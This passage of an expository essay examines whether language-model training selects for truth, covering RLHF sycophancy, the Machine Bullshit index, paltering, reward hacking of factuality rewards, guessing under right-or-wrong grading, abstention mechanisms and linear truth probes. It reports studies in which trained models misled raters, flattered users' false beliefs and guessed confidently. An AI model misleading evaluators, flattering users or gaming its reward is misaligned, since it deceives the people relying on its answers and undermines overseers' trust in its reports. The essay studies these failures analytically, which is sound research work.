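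Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. In the programming task, the raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with the results of the two simplest tests (0.59) than with correctness (0.49).

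### The "Machine Bullshit" index

In the reading task, the model may not have had the right answer to give. *Machine Bullshit* largely rules out this explanation by supplying the model with the facts. Its main experiment uses a shopping assistant that receives a list of three products' features. The customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. In some cases the list shows that the cheapest product has the feature, in others it shows that the product lacks it, and in the rest the information is missing.

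The experiment compared a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the list didn't say, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the product did have the feature, the share rose from 87.5% to 97.8%, as one would expect if training had made the model more likely to say yes in every case. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating.

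The paper's Bullshit Index is designed to separate this kind of indifference from honest error. To estimate the model's belief, the researchers ask it a multiple-choice question about a statement and record the probability p that it gives to the statement being true. They then record whether the model claims to the customer that the statement is true (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Over many cases, the index is

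1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. If the model asserts what it finds probable and denies the rest, the index is near 0. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. If the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs, the index is near 1. This matches Frankfurt's distinction between the liar and the bullshitter better than a test of accuracy would. Training for satisfaction raised the index by 0.285.

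That is good evidence that the training weakened the connection between the model's estimates and its claims. The index doesn't measure whether the estimates are correct, so a model that sincerely repeats popular myths would score well. It also needs a varied set of cases. A separate test gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini seemingly poor scores of 0.987 and 0.952, but it used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. A model that disclosed the flaw every time would always make the same claim, so its claims could not correlate with its estimates.

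The figures for this separate test also contradict one another. The paper gives correlations of −0.13 and −0.48, from which the formula yields index values of 0.87 and 0.52. The correlations would fit the published index if each were a tenth as large, so this may be a misprint.

The same training encouraged paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. A financial adviser palters if he mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. A test that scores each sentence as true or false would miss this. By the paper's estimate, paltering did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices after the training as before. That estimate is less reliable than the counts of false claims, because a language model decided which answers were paltering, and people who judged samples often disagreed about such labels.

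### Agreeing with the user

The shopper hopes that the product has the feature, and in many conversations the user hopes to have been right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This is one company's account of one release, without a controlled comparison.

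Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause more directly by testing reward models. They took factual questions, some from TruthfulQA, and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with several publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the mistake received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

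The formula for π suggests that optimising for these rewards should increase agreement on those prompts and reduce it on the others. Shapira and colleagues tested this by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers per prompt, the share of kept answers that agreed with the mistake rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second. Over the whole set, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its starting model.

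An agreeable answer can earn a lower reward than corrections even when most raters prefer it, because the reward model learns the odds that raters prefer one answer to another rather than counting votes. Suppose an agreeable answer is compared with ten possible corrections, all equally likely. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is especially clear. The agreeable answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds are about −0.1 because the strong preference for the clear correction outweighs the nine weaker preferences for agreement. The corrections therefore have the higher average reward.

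Where a reward model does have a bias towards agreement, it favours whatever the user believes. If one customer thinks the refund period is 30 days and another thinks it is 14, the model favours "yes" to both. A chatbot trained on it would give an answer that depends on what the customer believes. It would tell the first customer "30 days" whether or not that was true, so by Nozick's first condition it would not track the refund period.

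Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues think the second cause should be strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. If this untested conjecture is right, a company that relies on users' ratings of their own conversations should expect more sycophancy than one that employs separate raters.

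They also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the refund example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the flattering answer's advantage and return its probability to 0.5. This is the smallest change that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start. To apply it, developers must know which of the users' beliefs are false, which they can't learn from the approval ratings.

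These reward models were public, so the figure of 30% to 40% doesn't describe any particular commercial product. Wen and colleagues and *Machine Bullshit* trained small models that are now several generations old. The size of the effects could be quite different in the chatbots of 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a model being small, since it requires only a reward that favours the wrong answer.

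### What happens to confidence

Training on approval can also change how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, then answers it gives a probability of 70%, for example, are right 70% of the time. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI described the base model as highly calibrated on exam-style questions and found it less well calibrated after fine-tuning.

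The formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer on each of a set of yes-or-no questions, and those answers are right 70% of the time. Raters like these answers, so their reward is 2 higher than that of the alternatives. With β at 1, training raises their probability to 95%, although they are still right only 70% of the time. If the reward gap were the same for every question, one could calculate the old probabilities from the new ones. If the gap depends on how pleasant each answer is, the new probabilities mix the model's estimate with the raters' taste.

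In the example with the flattering answer, the chatbot's credence in the 30-day period, as Hofweber and colleagues measure it, would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 without any new evidence about the shop.

*Machine Bullshit* reports a newer measurement, which compares models' beliefs with their claims rather than their confidence with their accuracy. After training for satisfaction, its models asserted statements much more often, especially statements they rated as unlikely to be true when asked separately. The paper therefore suggests that the models' estimates of what was true had not become much worse but had less influence on what they told customers. If so, a false answer after this kind of training is poor evidence that the model lacks the information. The model might give the correct answer if the question were asked in another form.

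### Where raters can check

Raters often prefer true answers, particularly when they have the evidence in front of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the supplied text. A rater can catch these inventions by reading the text. The improvement required no separate fact-checker, and it came from training in which helpfulness ranked above truth.

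The gains were less clear on TruthfulQA, where raters would have to know that a popular belief is false. According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the detailed results describe the improvement as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the largest GPT-3 model's 85% of the time. This fits Reynolds's prediction that preference feedback improves conversation before it makes answers depend more on the facts.

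When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 replied with mystical nonsense about tasting enlightenment. InstructGPT, which was trained on human ratings, replied that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, but that there was no hard scientific evidence for any of the theories. This answer sounds far more responsible, but it still accepts the premise and invents the experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises, which would have given raters little chance to penalise such answers.

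By contrast, every rater can tell how to complete "Two plus two equals" correctly. Munn and colleagues gave this phrase to each available size of GPT-3 and InstructGPT 100 times, allowing only one word in reply. The larger GPT-3 models answered wrongly as often as a quarter of the time, apparently because George Orwell's novel *1984* has made "five" a famous continuation. With one exception, the versions trained on human feedback did not make this mistake.

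Munn and colleagues take this to show that different kinds of training construct different versions of truth, since they count "five" as a kind of literary truth. A simpler explanation is that the phrase can be read as either a sum or a quotation. ChatGPT correctly answered "four" to the sum and "five" when asked what the Party announces in the novel. The training had made the model treat the phrase as a sum, as most users would want.

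These successes don't show that approval training selects for truth, because selection for approval explains both the correct sums and the satisfied shoppers, while selection for truth explains only the sums. Truth may still be a standard for some of the model's states, because training may have preserved some of the network's mechanisms for their accuracy, such as those that keep a summary faithful to its text. To establish this for a given subject, Hofweber and colleagues would need to show that the raters could recognise a convincing falsehood and marked it down. On subjects where people can't do this reliably, the reward has to come from something else, such as an automatic check of the answer.

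## Does training on checked answers aim at truth?

Where raters cannot recognise a falsehood, a company can have a program score the answers instead. The training works much as it does with raters' approval, except that the reward, which engineers call a verifiable reward, no longer depends on what anyone prefers. If the task is to multiply 1241 by 123, the program gives a reward of 1 for 152,643 and 0 for any other number.

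Training on checked answers looks like what Hofweber and colleagues need for their argument, because a true answer gets a higher reward than a false one, whatever anyone thinks of it. How well it fits depends on what the checking program can check and how it scores "I don't know".

### What a check covers

| Check | What earns the reward | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A final answer that matches the stored one | The reasoning, or the key itself |
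| Unit tests | A program that gives the right output on chosen inputs | Its output on all other inputs |
| Proof checker | A formal proof in which every step follows the rules | The translation of the original problem into formal language |
| Reference text | A claim that the text supports | The text |

Training on a check that never makes a mistake can still fail to produce more correct answers if the check covers too little. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, the share of correct programs barely changed.

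When training checks only the final answer, a model gets the full reward even if two errors in its reasoning cancel out. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that large models trained only on outcomes tend to produce more false or invented statements in their reasoning, and it proposes a reward for factual accuracy at each step.

According to Reynolds, the training loop can have all five features of corrective control while the check is running, provided the check is adequate and sufficiently independent of the model. A mismatch between the answer and the target changes what the model produces. But when training ends, the company deploys the model without the checker, and the model keeps only its changed weights. Reynolds says such training can strengthen derivative answerability without making it live. His example is a model that has learned arithmetic against a checker but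 still can't tell whether today's figure is right.

Losing the checker matters a good deal for facts that can change, such as the shop's refund period, but little for multiplication, because the product of two numbers never changes.

### Scoring claims against Wikipedia

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Each claim in a biography can be true or false, but checking them by hand is slow. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that a professional takes nine minutes to check one short biography. They automated the checking in two ways.

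Both methods used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into single claims. One method used a small model to judge whether Wikipedia supported each claim, and scored the answer by the share of supported claims. The other used no outside text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a base model answered it 20 times. If 15 of the 20 replies were "the cello", the claim scored 0.75.

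The training then used pairs of answers to the same prompt and favoured the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Tian and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution for training on approval gives the reward for an answer as β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the remaining expression can go into the penalty for preference comparisons, and training can adjust the model directly.

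The tests covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that had not appeared in training. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sample answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version, trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
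| Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| The model's own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Human evaluators, who also used Wikipedia, confirmed the gain found by automatic scoring. For the older Llama 1, they rated 58% of the claims in biographies correct after imitation and 85% after training on Wikipedia scores.

Since the people in the test were new, the model could hardly have learned their birthplaces from the training biographies. It must have learned something more general, probably to include more of the claims it already had good grounds for. Part of the change may be stylistic, because the trained models also wrote plainer, less conversational sentences. But training on Wikipedia scores raised the number of correct claims and lowered the number of wrong ones, so the model did not become more accurate merely by writing less.

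The confidence method cut the wrong claims in biographies by 60% without checking them against any source. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score is the share of the 20 replies that fall into the largest group, whatever the original claim was. A biography that makes Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would therefore get the highest score for that claim if the model answered "the cello" every time. The method rewards a model for writing about topics on which its answers are consistent. This helps because consistent answers are more often right, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently, such as repeating a popular myth.

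Later work had to address models that exploit the reward. If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a model can raise it by making only a few safe claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that rewarding factual accuracy alone had unintended results, and that models could still inflate a combined reward for accuracy and detail by adding less relevant material. Its method therefore also rewards relevance to the question.

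*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward, in which a model compares the whole answer with web pages collected in advance and gives it one of two scores. The researchers dropped prompts for which they had found fewer than three reliable pages, so the training covered only subjects that are well documented online. For comparison, they also trained with a graded factuality score, but had to stop halfway because the model was getting worse at other tasks. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses a body of reference text to reward the intermediate steps of answering factual questions.

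All these methods reward claims that the reference supports, and those claims are only as accurate as the reference. Such a reward is still more closely connected to the facts than the approval of a rater who can't check the answer.

### Why prediction alone produces errors on rare facts

Checked answers are meant to repair errors that come from pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these errors would occur even if the training text contained no falsehoods.

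Their proof compares generating statements with judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements (including "I don't know") and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Suppose a judge sees a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors. Any language model can act as this judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's rate of generating errors then satisfies

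error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Training on prediction tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities for these statements would lower the penalty.

To prove this, suppose the judge accepts a share a of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they account for at least a share a of what the model generates. Suppose the judge also rejects a share b of the valid statements. If δ is small, the model must give statements below the threshold a total probability of roughly b. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and errors account for the rest. The model therefore generates errors at a rate of at least a + b, less the two small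 terms. Because each kind of statement makes up half the mixture, a + b is twice the judge's error rate.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and abstaining, and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday. If the date isn't in the training data, a model can't tell which date is right, and it will generate wrong dates if it imitates text in which people state birthdays.

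The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how often this happens. If many facts appear only once, the text probably omits many others of the same kind, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a lower bound of this sort in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer proof extends it to models that answer questions and can abstain. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

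The calculation assumes that the facts are arbitrary and independent of one another. It doesn't explain every made-up answer. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version in Nature, suggest that the network causes these errors because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

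The proof also does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could make no errors by answering only what they cover and outputting "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict human text very poorly. Fine-tuning can move a model in that direction, though this increases δ. In this sense some loss of calibration is desirable, unlike the overconfidence that training on approval can produce.

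### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such answers survive fine-tuning because of the way developers grade models.

Let c be the probability that a model's best answer is right. Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Answering therefore earns c points on average, which is better than "I don't know" whenever c is above 0. A random guess at a day of the year, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

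To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t between 0 and 1, announcing it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0. The average score for answering is now

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t.

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives "30 days" a 0.6 probability of being right, and the threshold is 0.75. A wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2), so answering scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. Under ordinary grading, the same answer scores +0.6 on average. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9.

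This arithmetic applies to training on an answer key. A reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise selects for true answers, but also for guessing whenever the model lacks one. A student who bluffs through an exam wants to give right answers, yet writes some down without knowing whether they are true. So a reward can depend entirely on truth and still encourage something like Frankfurt's bullshit. With a penalty for errors, training can also favour internal states that indicate how likely an answer is to be right, because a model needs them to decide when to abstain.

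Stating the threshold in the question matters because how cautious a model should be depends on the situation. A wrong guess at an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess at how many people a lift can carry. Unless the question states the threshold, a model suited to one setting will guess too often or too rarely in another. Stating it means one model can in principle do best at every threshold.

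Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty. But a benchmark affects a model only if the developer trains on similar rewards or uses the scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues say that developers do this throughout. That is plausible, but the researchers have not measured how much of the guessing comes from it. At least one company, Anthropic, has started to report a "net score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

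### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Training a model only on correct answers can also encourage it to guess. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its chatbot on a thousand questions from its records, and the base model's training data contained only half of the answers. For the other half, fine-tuning rewards specific answers that the model could not have produced from its earlier training. The model may learn those answers, but it may also learn to give specific answers to questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

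Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of new facts in the training questions. The model learned new facts more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew. As it eventually learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the finding, hallucinations can become rarer at first and increase only later. A developer who stops training early may avoid most of that increase, but the model won't have learned most of the new facts.

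Fine-tuning a chatbot to keep it up to date can make it less reliable, even when every training answer is true and the training therefore rewards truth. This is because the training doesn't take into account what the model had already learned.

### How often models are wrong and how often they abstain

An accuracy figure does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary on the company's website, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

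Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models on the same questions at default settings. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They report the scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the following shares of wrong answers, accurate to about a percentage point.

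| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | With safeguard: right | With safeguard: wrong | With safeguard: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, for different reasons. Gemini answered far more questions correctly but hardly ever abstained on the rest. Claude abstained on about half of the questions it didn't get right. When Claude answered, it was wrong 45% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 and Grok 4, so its abstentions had not made its remaining answers more reliable than theirs.

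All four companies have since released newer models, whose rates of wrong answers may well be lower. SimpleQA's questions were also chosen because an earlier model had answered them incorrectly, so chatbots should be wrong less often in everyday use. The pattern generalizes better than the rates. The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a developer using ordinary grading would have to count the result as worse.

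Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than one in ten of the answers given were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

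### How a model comes to say that it can't answer

Companies can teach a model to abstain by example. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding difficult questions to the fine-tuning data with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't have enough information to answer that." But if a person chooses questions because they look hard, the model may learn to abstain on hard-looking questions, including some it could answer.

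Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced what happens inside the fine-tuned model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model's calculations with a large set of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular name. They worked out which features strengthened or weakened others, then switched some on or off to see whether the model's answer changed as expected.

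Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks a question. Unless something suppresses these features, the model declines to answer. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball" because the familiar name activated other features that suppressed the group. An invented name, Michael Batkin, did not suppress it, so the model declined. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

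The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had apparently activated the features for familiar names, which suppressed the default, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, but a correct answer requires a particular fact about the person. The model can usually recall such a fact when the name is familiar, and it produces a confident error when it can't.

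The study covers one small model, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It still shows that "I can't answer" can be more than a stock phrase, since that reply depended on something about the model's stored information.

### Is abstention a sense of one's own ignorance?

The fact that a model learned to abstain in training doesn't settle whether it has a sense of its own ignorance. Children also learn to say "I don't know", some of them to avoid work. The answer depends on what triggers the response. Under an adapted version of Nozick's conditions, abstention tracks ignorance if the model would abstain when it lacked the answer and would not abstain when it had it.

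The Karpathy example fails this test, because the model lacked the answer and produced one anyway. To find out how general the failure is, one could ask a model about obscure facts concerning famous people, and about obscure people using questions it demonstrably can answer correctly. A model that responds only to familiarity would answer too often in the first case and abstain too often in the second.

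Another useful test would change what a model has learned but keep the questions the same. Suppose researchers teach a model one new fact about Michael Batkin, that he plays chess. If abstention depends on whether the model has learned the answer, it should now answer when asked which game he plays but still decline to give his birthday. If abstention depends on his name, the responses to both questions should change, or neither should. Comparing two models that have learned different facts would serve a similar purpose. Each should abstain on questions whose answers it hasn't learned itself, not on questions that the model used to write its training examples couldn't answer.

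The results with stated penalties are mixed evidence. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, which they would not have done if they had only learned to attach a fixed phrase to certain questions. But a model could also abstain more by declining questions at random, or by declining those that merely look difficult. To rule this out, its remaining answers would have to become more accurate as it abstained more, until they met each threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and the four models did not achieve it at the two higher penalties.

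The safeguard that compares two answers is more encouraging. It caught most of the wrong answers from three of the four models without consulting any outside source. When a model hasn't learned a date, it tends to produce different dates on different attempts, which is evidence of ignorance that a single answer doesn't show. In the experiment, however, the system used that evidence only after a second attempt and a comparison. Like a person who admits to guessing only after being asked everything twice, it perhaps has some sense of its own ignorance, but a poor one.

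## Does the model itself separate true statements from false ones?

Comparing two answers can detect a model's ignorance using only its outputs. Researchers have also looked for signs of truth and falsehood in a model's internal activity. If a base model already separates true statements from false ones, fine-tuning doesn't have to create the distinction and may only have to make the model use it.

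### How a truth probe works

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. To build a probe, a researcher collects the activations for statements already labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and trains a simple classifier on them.

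Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common design. They take the activation h at the last token of the statement, subtract the average activation μ over the training statements, and compute

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ is the function that turned reward gaps into preferences, and w is a list of 4,096 weights set by training. These weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability of "true". One can also find a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

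The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks the false ones higher.

A probe's success on its training statements is not evidence by itself that the model separates true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues trained their simplest probe, which has 4,096 weights, on 1,116 statements, and a classifier of that size can usually fit that many labels even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on new statements, preferably on new topics, because a probe may rely on a quirk of its training statements. In a further test, called intervention, researchers add the direction to the activations or subtract it while the model is running, and see whether the output changes.

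In an early experiment, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They trained it on five topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same results. The classifier was right about 83% of the time with activations from the middle of Llama 2, but only 54% of the time with activations from BERT, an older language model. For a third model, OPT, accuracy at the best layer was 71% on these statements but only about 64% on sentences that OPT had generated.

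Burns and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations without using any labels. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction along which the two probabilities add up to 1 and are not both near one half. Truth has this property, but so do other features. If a text mentions somebody with firm opinions, for example, whether she would agree with a statement also changes when the statement is negated. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites evidence that such methods fail when truth is not the most prominent feature of the statements.

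Marks and Tegmark tried to find where a model stores a statement's truth. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), they gave a model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied single activations from one run into the other to see which ones shifted the answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Three groups of activations did. The group at the city's name presumably represented the city, and the group at the end of the prompt already contained the coming answer. The third group, over the statement's last word and full stop, was their candidate for a representation of truth.

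### Where probes fail

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four standards, which a good score alone does not meet. The representation should be right about things the model can be expected to have learned (accuracy). It should be consistent across related statements, such as a statement and its negation (coherence), and work the same way across subjects (uniformity). The model's output should also depend on it (use).

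The first problem was coherence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements. They also argued that a successful probe doesn't show that a model has beliefs, since the probe could be detecting another feature that correlates with truth in the chosen statements.

Poulis and colleagues traced this failure through the layers of Llama 3.1. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect by layer 4. But on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. They probably detected whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer once "not" is added. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well. The early failure therefore doesn't show that the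 model lacks a distinction that survives negation, since one can be found deeper in the network.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's result, suggesting that success with negation depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a threshold far too low to show that a model has a belief.

It is harder for a model to separate true from false in the same way across different kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues made statements more difficult without changing the subject, using examples such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the direction that best separated true from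 false almost perpendicular to the original one. They tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more uniform. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes were little affected by a change of register but broke down even when moved from one collection of exam questions to another.

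Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model may have a general distinction between true and false statements even when a probe trained on one subject does poorly on others. The probe may learn a mixture of general features and features specific to its subject, and the specific ones make it less accurate elsewhere. A single probe trained on all their subjects together did well on all of them. But after they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for only one subject. The model seems to have several overlapping distinctions, some broader than others.

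### Why prediction might produce the distinction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for why a base model would separate true statements from false ones, even though it has no obvious need to. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can detect that the text so far is accurate should rely more on its stored facts when predicting the next token. The paper proves that, in a simplified network, a mechanism for adjusting confidence in this way also makes true and false statements separable by a direction in the network's internal representations.

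An invented example shows how much such a model could gain. Suppose a model's stored fact comes next 99% of the time in reliable documents and 20% of the time in unreliable ones, and half of all documents are reliable. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by predicting the stored fact with a probability of 0.595. If we count only whether the stored fact comes next, its average penalty is 0.675, compared with 0.278 for a model that can tell them apart.

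This fits Hofweber and colleagues' claim that pre-training gives internal states only the function of helping with prediction. It also suggests that the network can compare the text only with what it has stored, so it would probably treat a popular myth as true if it had stored that myth as a fact.

### What fine-tuning does to the direction

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with two fine-tuned versions, one trained only on example answers and the other Meta's finished "Instruct" model. They computed a truth direction in each model from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. They then tested whether the base model's direction could classify statements in the fine-tuned models and change their answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". An effect of 1 means the intervention shifted the answer's probabilities as far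 as possible.

| Statements about | Accuracy in Instruct, own direction | Accuracy in Instruct, base model's direction | Effect on answers, own direction | Effect on answers, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
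| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the fine-tuned model's own, and experiments with Mistral models gave the same result. The base model's refusal direction worked much less well. Adding it made the Instruct model refuse only 8% of the harmless requests, while adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The comparison can therefore detect a change made by fine-tuning, and it found hardly any for plain facts.

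One weakness is that Du and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces "TRUE" or "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark found that activations at this position encode the answer the model is about to give. Part of what fine-tuning preserved may therefore be a representation of which of the two words the model is about to output.

Ying and colleagues did find a change when the user has an opinion. They asked models multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They collected the cases where the model switched to that answer. In the base versions of two Llama models, a probe trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 for distinguishing these answers from ones the model had not changed. In the chat versions,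 the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59.

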